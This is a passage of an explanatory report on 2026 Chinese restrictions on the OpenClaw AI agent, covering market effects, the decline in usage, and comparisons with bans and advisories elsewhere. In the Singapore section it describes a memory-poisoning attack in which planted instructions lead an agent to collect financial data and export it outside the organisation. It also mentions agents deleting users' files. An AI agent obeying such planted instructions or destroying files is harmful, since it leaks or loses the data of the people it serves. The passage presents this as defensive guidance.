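Kendra Schaefer, a partner at the consultancy Trivium China, offered a simpler explanation for some of the disorder. Schaefer told Bloomberg that Chinese regulators usually respond to new technologies with "extraordinary speed", but adoption of OpenClaw and other agents was "still outpacing them". On this view, the security authorities and the subsidy offices had not yet had time to coordinate. That can be only part of the explanation, because MIIT had published its first warning about OpenClaw on February 5, a month before the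 Wuxi and Longhua drafts.

### Share prices

Investors had been buying shares in companies connected with OpenClaw. On March 10, the day before news of the notices, Tencent rose 7.3% in Hong Kong, its best day in a year, after launching WorkBuddy. Zhipu, which develops language models, rose 13% after releasing its own version of OpenClaw, according to China Daily's *Tencent, Zhipu shares jump on AI agents tapping into OpenClaw* (2026).

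The Online Citizen says Chinese AI and technology shares fell after reports of the restrictions, but it doesn't name companies or give amounts. Some of the fall may have come from investors taking profits after the previous day's jump. Investors may also have read "China moves to curb" as the start of a wider crackdown, which would have mattered far more to Tencent than losing some users in state offices.

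No crackdown on the companies followed. In April, the newsletter Tech Buzz China reported that Zhipu and its rival MiniMax each had a market value of about $40 billion. It said that usage of both companies' models and revenue from selling access to them were growing rapidly, and credited agents like OpenClaw. Results available by April would mostly cover business before the notices, so they aren't evidence that demand was unaffected, but investors evidently still expected strong demand.

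### Paying for removal

By March 12, sellers on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, were charging about 299 yuan ($44) to uninstall OpenClaw, and some asked as much as $87. The Online Citizen, which cites Business Insider for these prices, adds that some sellers promised to remove leftover files and possible viruses, and that home visits cost more. Users joked about a "lobster three-piece combo", in which a customer pays one person to install the agent, another to configure it and a third to remove it.

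Some customers may have been state employees clearing their laptops before a security check. But the listings were open to everyone, and they show that sellers hoped for business without showing how many copies they removed. A bank would also be unlikely to want a stranger from Xianyu working on its computers. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) wrote on April 5 that the people who used to install OpenClaw were now earning money by removing it and repairing the damage, such as by recovering files it had deleted. That suggests many customers were disappointed users.

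### Usage from March to the autumn

By September the United States had more OpenClaw installations than China. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, reported this for the news site Semafor and quoted a Chinese technology outlet that called the lobster a "relic of the past". The article gives no count for either country. In mid-March SecurityScorecard had found far more in China, and two other counts of exposed installations also put China ahead:

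| Date (2026) | Who counted | Worldwide | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | Censys | 63,070 | About half, on Chinese cloud services | Not given |
| Undated | An online "watchboard" | 605,904 | 345,097 | 151,562 |

The Censys figures come from longform.social (2026), which places about 14,000 of the installations on Tencent's cloud, 12,000 on Alibaba's and 5,400 on Baidu's. The other row is weaker because it comes from a short summary, in fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, of a page that also advertises a product for securing agents.

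Two counts by the same scanner are more informative than counts by different ones. Censys found just over 21,000 installations on January 31 and three times as many on March 31, almost three weeks after the March 11 news of the notices. Some of that growth must have come before the news, and the number may already have been falling by the end of March. If Capelouto is right, the United States overtook China after these counts, either because people in China removed their copies or because Americans installed more.

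Other measures show a steep worldwide decline. They appear in 虎嗅's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026) ("OpenClaw 2.0 fails to stop users leaving"):

- Weekly downloads from npm, the main online library for JavaScript software, passed 1.5 million in mid-March and had returned to their level before the craze by the end of August.
- Visits to the project's GitHub page halved in April, from a peak of about 28.8 million to 14.2 million, and were below 10 million before the release of OpenClaw 2.0.
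- The project gained about 5,900 GitHub stars a day in February and March but only about 800 a week in late August, roughly a fiftieth of the earlier rate. Hermes Agent, a rival, was gaining nearly 9,000 a week.

Google searches for OpenClaw followed the same course. They peaked in March, fell sharply in April and were close to zero by July, according to 快科技's *可能是史上最火的AI产品 OpenClaw小龙虾热度几乎归零* (2026) ("Interest in OpenClaw, possibly the hottest AI product ever, is almost zero"). But China blocks Google, so these data mostly reflect interest outside China.

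### Why people stopped using it

Most explanations start with how hard the program was to use. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company Qihoo 360, said in March that configuring it was extremely difficult for ordinary people. Those who managed it often found that it handled fixed routines but failed when the layout of a web page or document changed. Many spent longer correcting the agent than the job would have taken by hand, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026) ("Tencent's QClaw to close, ending the campaign for everyone to raise lobsters").

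Capelouto blames high token charges as well as the difficulty of the software, and Qi reports that some users were spending several hundred yuan a day. DoNews reported that on April 4 Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their subscriptions for OpenClaw, and 虎嗅 says this doubled costs for those who switched to paying by use. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so the change probably hurt OpenClaw more in other countries. It helps explain the worldwide fall in April, but not why China dropped behind the United States.

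Competition may explain that better. Chinese companies had their own agents by then, and 快科技 argues that OpenClaw could never be as convenient as a product that comes with its maker's own language model. Someone who switched from OpenClaw to a closed Tencent product would no longer appear in a count of OpenClaw installations, even while using an AI agent as much as before.

The notices are a poor explanation for a decline this broad. They covered state bodies in one country, but downloads and GitHub activity fell worldwide. The published counts would also have shown little of their effect, because scanners miss copies behind an office firewall. The Chinese press describes a user more like a clerk at a private company who gave up in April, after a supplier changed the layout of its quotes and the agent filled in the wrong cells.

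The notices could still have had an effect beyond state offices. Private employers might have copied the banks, and people who have never worked for the state also take warnings from Beijing seriously. 凤凰网 lists security worries among the reasons the public lost enthusiasm, but users had reasons to worry besides the notices, such as deleted files and malicious skills. The Wire China says that a backlash from "lobster victims" pushed regulators to act. If so, the same bad experiences may have led both to the official restrictions and to people giving up the program, and the two would have coincided even if the notices had no effect on usage.

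### Versions for employers

Chinese companies turned towards business customers soon after the notices. On March 22, Baidu released DuMate, a version for companies that has a sealed-off environment and controls over what the agent may do. Tencent followed on April 2 with ClawPro, which lets an employer limit how many tokens its staff use. Tencent was still holding installation events for the public in Shenzhen on March 21.

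An IT department would want controls like these before it approved an agent, so the notices may have increased demand for them. But the notices are very unlikely to have prompted the work, because Baidu launched only eleven days after the news. The companies also had a commercial reason to change strategy. QClaw, Tencent's version for ordinary users, attracted several million people within a week of its trial in March, but most used it for free and many soon stopped opening it.

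In late August, Tencent had to add capacity for WorkBuddy quickly as demand for its newest model surged, according to 第一财经's *AI进化速递丨OpenClaw 2.0正式发布* (2026) ("AI briefing: OpenClaw 2.0 officially released"). On September 24, Tencent announced that QClaw would close on December 24 and offered to move users' conversations to WorkBuddy.

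## How does this compare with other restrictions?

Many employers and some governments have kept OpenClaw or other AI tools off office computers, usually for the same security reasons as in China. Unnamed sources had also described similar unpublished Chinese instructions about foreign technology before, on iPhones in 2023 and on Nvidia chips in 2025. The OpenClaw notices stand out because they cover government agencies, the largest banks and reportedly even soldiers' families, and because no official has acknowledged them.

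### Earlier cases in China

In early September 2023, news organisations reported that Chinese officials could no longer use iPhones at work. *China says it has not banned purchase, use of foreign phone brands*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, says existing curbs had widened, with some central government agencies telling staff to stop using their Apple phones at work. Zhou (2023), in *FM: No policy issued to ban purchase, use of iPhones* in the state-owned China Daily, adds that the reported rule barred the phones from the office.

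Apple's shares fell about 3% on September 6, according to Fortune's *China’s ban on iPhones at some government agencies over security fears* (2023). Because the story hurt a large foreign company's share price, the government probably found it harder to say nothing than it did with OpenClaw, a free program with no shareholders.

A week later, a reporter from the Japanese broadcaster TV Asahi asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs to confirm the ban and say whether the ministry itself banned iPhones. In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 13, 2023* (2023), Mao said that China "did not issue any law, regulation or policy document" banning the purchase and use of foreign phones. Mao did not answer the question about the ministry itself, but mentioned media reports of security issues with iPhones and urged phone companies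 to obey China's data laws.

The reports about iPhones could still have been true, even though the ministry's answer sounds like a denial. An agency can tell its staff at a meeting to leave their iPhones at home without issuing a law, regulation or policy document. The remark about security issues also sounds more like a reason for such a rule than evidence against one. If asked about OpenClaw in March 2026, the ministry could have given much the same answer without contradicting Bloomberg or Reuters.

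The iPhone case is also a precedent for restricting employees' own devices. As Zhou describes it, the iPhone rule was stricter than the OpenClaw phone ban that Bloomberg reported, which applied only to phones on the employer's network.

The notices about Nvidia's H20 are closer in form to the OpenClaw notices. The H20 is a less advanced AI processor that Nvidia could sell in China again after the Trump administration reversed an effective US ban. *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (Bloomberg Government, August 12, 2025) reported that Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms over the past few weeks, discouraging them from using the chip. The sources were again unnamed people familiar with the matter. The guidance most strongly discouraged state enterprises and private companies from using H20s for government or national security work.

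Like the OpenClaw notices, these notices discouraged use in general and set stricter terms for sensitive work. But they concerned the equipment firms chose, not what employees installed, and they explicitly covered private companies. Neither set of notices has a known issuer, unlike the internet regulator's reported order about an Nvidia chip a month later.

### The Claude Code warning

On July 8, 2026, four months after the OpenClaw notices, the Chinese industry ministry's vulnerability platform, NVDB, warned about another AI agent, this time in public. Its WeChat post concerned Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and checking software. According to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*, an AFP report, NVDB said the tool could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic's servers without consent.

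The warning applied to Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, which date from April to late June, according to *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026). NVDB told organisations and users to check their systems immediately, then uninstall these versions or upgrade to one without the code at issue. It also advised organisations to monitor their network traffic more closely for unauthorised leaks.

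A back door usually means a hidden way into a system. NVDB was describing data going out, which is closer to covert tracking, and Anthropic had already admitted to that. The previous week, after reports in the specialist press, the Claude Code engineer Thariq Shihipar said on X that the company had launched the code in March as an experiment (quoted in a fuller copy of the AFP story on ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The code was meant to stop unauthorised resellers and protect against distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He said the next day's release should remove it completely.

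The two sides agreed that the hidden code had existed but disagreed about what to call it. The News' *China warns of ‘security backdoor’ in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports that Anthropic described it as an anti-abuse measure. That may well have been its purpose, but it does not address the complaint that users had not consented.

Anthropic also replied that people in China should not have been using Claude Code at all. The company blocks access from China, and developers there get around the block with VPNs or resellers. By advising users to upgrade, NVDB was in effect giving official advice on how to keep using a product that Anthropic does not let people in China use.

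Alibaba was stricter than NVDB. In the week before NVDB's warning, it told employees that it would ban Claude Code from July 10 for security reasons, according to AFP, which cites people familiar with the matter. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a broader order covering Anthropic's tools in general. Alibaba may also have had other motives, since Anthropic had accused it in June of trying to copy its models, and Alibaba sells its own coding tool, Qoder. Alibaba evidently did not need a published official warning before banning an AI tool, and some of the state bodies that restricted OpenClaw in March may have acted just as independently.

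Some coverage again made the official position sound stricter than it was. Constantin opens the article by saying that China has told companies to "drop" Claude Code, but later mentions the option to upgrade. Installing the new version would have been enough to comply with NVDB's request.

Four days after the warning, Stan (2026), in *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged*, predicted that Chinese alternatives would benefit, naming ByteDance's Trae, Tencent's CodeBuddy, Zhipu's ZCode and Qoder. In the United States, two House committees were investigating American companies that build on Chinese models, and had written to the coding company Cursor and to Airbnb.

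The Claude Code warning also supports the view that NVDB's main objection to OpenClaw was not its foreign origin. In July NVDB openly blamed a foreign company for collecting Chinese users' data, and it could have raised a similar objection to OpenClaw in March. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's hidden code gave NVDB something specific to object to.

### Hong Kong's instruction

The closest parallel to the notices is in Hong Kong, which is part of China but runs its own civil service. On March 16, five days after news of the notices broke, Sun Dong, the secretary for innovation, technology and industry, told reporters that all government bureaus and departments had been instructed not to install OpenClaw on computers connected to government networks. RTHK's *IT chief urges caution over OpenClaw security risks* (2026) quotes Sun citing excessive permissions, data leakage and system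 intrusion.

This was a change of position. In the days after the Bloomberg report, The Standard described only a general duty to assess the risks before installing any software. GMT8 Press, a weaker source, reported that Hong Kong's digital office said it had not told departments to stop using OpenClaw. The mainland notices may have prompted the stricter position, although Sun's stated reasons concerned only the software.

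Accounts differ slightly on who issued the instruction. RTHK's quotation attributes it to the Digital Policy Office, while in The Star's *Hong Kong warns govt departments not to install AI tool OpenClaw* (2026), Sun attributes it to the Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau, which the office belongs to. The Star also quotes Sun saying the rule applied "at the present stage", which left room to lift it later.

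Like mainland cities, Hong Kong promoted the technology at the same time. The Standard's *Financial chief calls for improvements to OpenClaw amid cybersecurity concerns* reports that Paul Chan, the financial secretary, thought OpenClaw could reshape the labour market by taking over repetitive tasks. Chan also wanted the city to supply data and test cases to mainland AI companies. The Hong Kong government kept the program off its own networks and said so openly, which suggests that the mainland's combination of subsidies and restrictions was not especially unusual.

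### Bans by other employers

Employers outside China had restricted OpenClaw before the notices. FNNews' *AI Freely Controls Computers* (2026) reported on February 9 that the South Korean search company Naver, chat app company Kakao and second-hand marketplace Danggeun had told staff, including developers, that they could not freely use it at work. A Kakao representative confirmed the company's notice and said it was meant to protect information assets. All three companies chose a general restriction even though they have many engineers who could configure the program safely.

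The University of Helsinki's ban, which took effect on May 7, is the best documented. The university published its reasons, which included ethics and data protection as well as security, and concluded that OpenClaw posed more risk than it was willing to accept. It had already found copies on its centrally managed devices, though nobody had reported any damage.

The University of Helsinki also specified whether its ban covers similar agents and how to get an exemption, which the reports on the Chinese notices leave open. The ban covers similar agents, such as IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot, because an open-source project can change its name and reappear in new versions. Researchers studying AI can apply to the dean of the Faculty of Science for an exemption. An approved agent must run in an isolated environment with restricted accounts made for the purpose. It may process only open or synthetic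 data, which would rule out the supplier quotes in the purchasing clerk's mailbox.

The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology prohibits using OpenClaw for university work and strongly discourages installing it on any computer the university manages. A cautious expert could therefore still experiment with the program.

### Advice in Singapore and Taiwan

Singapore published detailed conditions for using OpenClaw instead of banning it. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the digital sector, released the first document, *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw*, on May 14, 2026. The document draws on the experience of companies including Microsoft and Tencent, and of GovTech, the government's technology agency. At least one public body had therefore tried the program, as the Futian district in Shenzhen had.

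IMDA advises against installing OpenClaw on a main work or personal device that contains sensitive data, and against using the open-source version in critical systems. It recommends using several agents with narrow jobs rather than one with broad access. It also says that each agent should have its own accounts, and that the controls for stopping an agent should run on a system the agent cannot change. IMDA tells organisations to test these limits by asking the agent to do something forbidden and checking that it fails.

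One reason for such caution is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent remembers across sessions. In IMDA's example, the attacker plants one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and separately plants another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they make the agent leak the data the next time someone asks for a report.

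The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore followed on May 28 with a shorter version, *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), which has separate advice for individuals and organisations. The advisory recommends that organisations require human approval before an agent sends external messages or deletes critical data, and that they enforce this through the system as well as through written instructions to the model. It also recommends rebuilding the agent's whole environment after a break-in, because a restart would leave a poisoned memory in place.

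Under this advice, the purchasing clerk's employer could still let an agent compare supplier quotes. The agent would run on a separate machine with its own mailbox. The clerk would forward the three quotes there, and the agent would wait for approval before emailing anyone outside the organisation. This takes more work than a ban, but the employer keeps the benefit of the agent.

China's public technical advice is broadly similar to Singapore's. *Agentic AI security risks*, an overview by the international law firm Freshfields, summarises draft guidelines that a Chinese standards committee issued in late March. The guidelines call on enterprises to keep a central register of approved agents, scan their networks for unapproved ones and train staff. Some Chinese state bodies reportedly received stricter instructions as well.

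On March 25, Taiwan's Administration for Cyber Security (2026) also issued advice, titled *小心AI代理變資安破口* ("Beware of AI agents becoming a security hole"). The agency warned that the risks came from the design of such agents, not from any single flaw, and recommended five safeguards to organisations and the public. It did not announce a ban.

No national government outside China seems to have publicly barred OpenClaw by name from its own computers. Some have restricted other AI tools.

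### Governments and other AI tools

Taiwan was much stricter about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, than about OpenClaw. Its Ministry of Digital Affairs advised agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to restrict DeepSeek's products to prevent data leaks that could threaten national security (*DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*). In October 2026, a US Homeland Security order similarly barred civilian federal agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products because sensitive data could reach Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US orders civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems*.

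Both governments named the supplier's country as part of the danger, but Sweden's concern was whether the supplier had a formal agreement with the Government Offices, which include the prime minister's office and the ministries. From October 26, staff there could no longer open ChatGPT or Claude from their work computers, a block Euronews reported in *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). InternetUA's *Уряд Швеції заблокував ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп’ютерах* (2026) ("Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude on office computers"), which cites Swedish public broadcasters, reports that the office's head of digitalisation said using AI services without such an agreement could harm information security.

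Microsoft's Copilot remained available, and some employees could still reach ChatGPT and Claude through an internal platform called Intric. DeepSeek was already blocked. OpenClaw would have trouble meeting the Swedish test, because a volunteer project has no supplier to sign an agreement and take responsibility for the software. A product such as Tencent's ClawPro at least has a supplier.

Sweden also withheld some details. After an internal review, the office tightened the protection around Copilot but refused to describe the changes, for security reasons. Governments often have good reasons to withhold technical details of their defences, but those reasons rarely justify concealing that a rule exists.

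### What was common and what was unusual

The table compares the main cases on the same points.

| Case | Issuer named | Text published | Who or what it covered | Reason | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw notices, China, March 2026 | No | No | Agencies and state firms, including the largest banks; some personal phones | Security | Unnamed sources only |
| iPhones, China, 2023 | No | No | Staff at some agencies and firms | Security, by implication | Ministry denied any law or policy document |
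| H20 chips, China, 2025 | No | No | A range of firms, state and private | Strictest for government and security work | Unnamed sources only |
| Claude Code, NVDB, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | All users of certain versions | Hidden data collection | Public warning |
| Claude Code, Alibaba, July 2026 | Yes | No | Alibaba's employees | Security | Unnamed sources only |
| OpenClaw, Hong Kong, March 2026 | Yes | Minister's statement only | Computers on government networks | Security | Minister, on the record |
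| OpenClaw, University of Helsinki, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Centrally managed devices | Security, ethics, data protection | University website |
| OpenClaw, Singapore, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Anyone; advice only | Security | Public advisory |

Keeping OpenClaw off work machines was common, and so were China's reasons for doing it. Approval rules were also common. Helsinki has one for researchers, and Hong Kong required a risk assessment before any installation. Such rules predate AI agents. *DPO's response to media enquiries on government staff's use of personal webmail*, from Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office, describes a 2024 reminder to departments about personal webmail, public cloud storage and chat services on office computers.

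It is also not unusual that the text of the notices is private. Employers seldom publish their internal IT rules, and Hong Kong seems to have released only the minister's account of its instruction. The Taipei Times version of the Bloomberg story uses the phrase "private memos", which could describe routine messages in any large organisation. The Chinese notices differ from those in Hong Kong and Helsinki because no responsible official has described them. That is less unusual within China, as the H20 and iPhone cases show.

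The Chinese restrictions were more unusual in the devices and people they covered. Hong Kong's rule applied only to computers on the government network and Helsinki's only to devices the university manages, while some of the Chinese bans reportedly extended to personal phones. The earlier iPhone restrictions also affected officials' own devices. None of these cases has an equivalent of the reported ban for military families, which is one more reason to treat that claim with caution.

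The reported duty to notify superiors of existing copies is also unusual among these cases. Helsinki found installations on its own devices, and NVDB told organisations to check for Claude Code themselves.

The lack of a public explanation matters most to people who have to apply the rule. A researcher in Helsinki can look up whether IronClaw counts as OpenClaw and which dean to ask for an exemption, but a purchasing clerk at a Chinese state bank who wants to try Tencent's version has to rely on whatever the bank's IT department has passed on.
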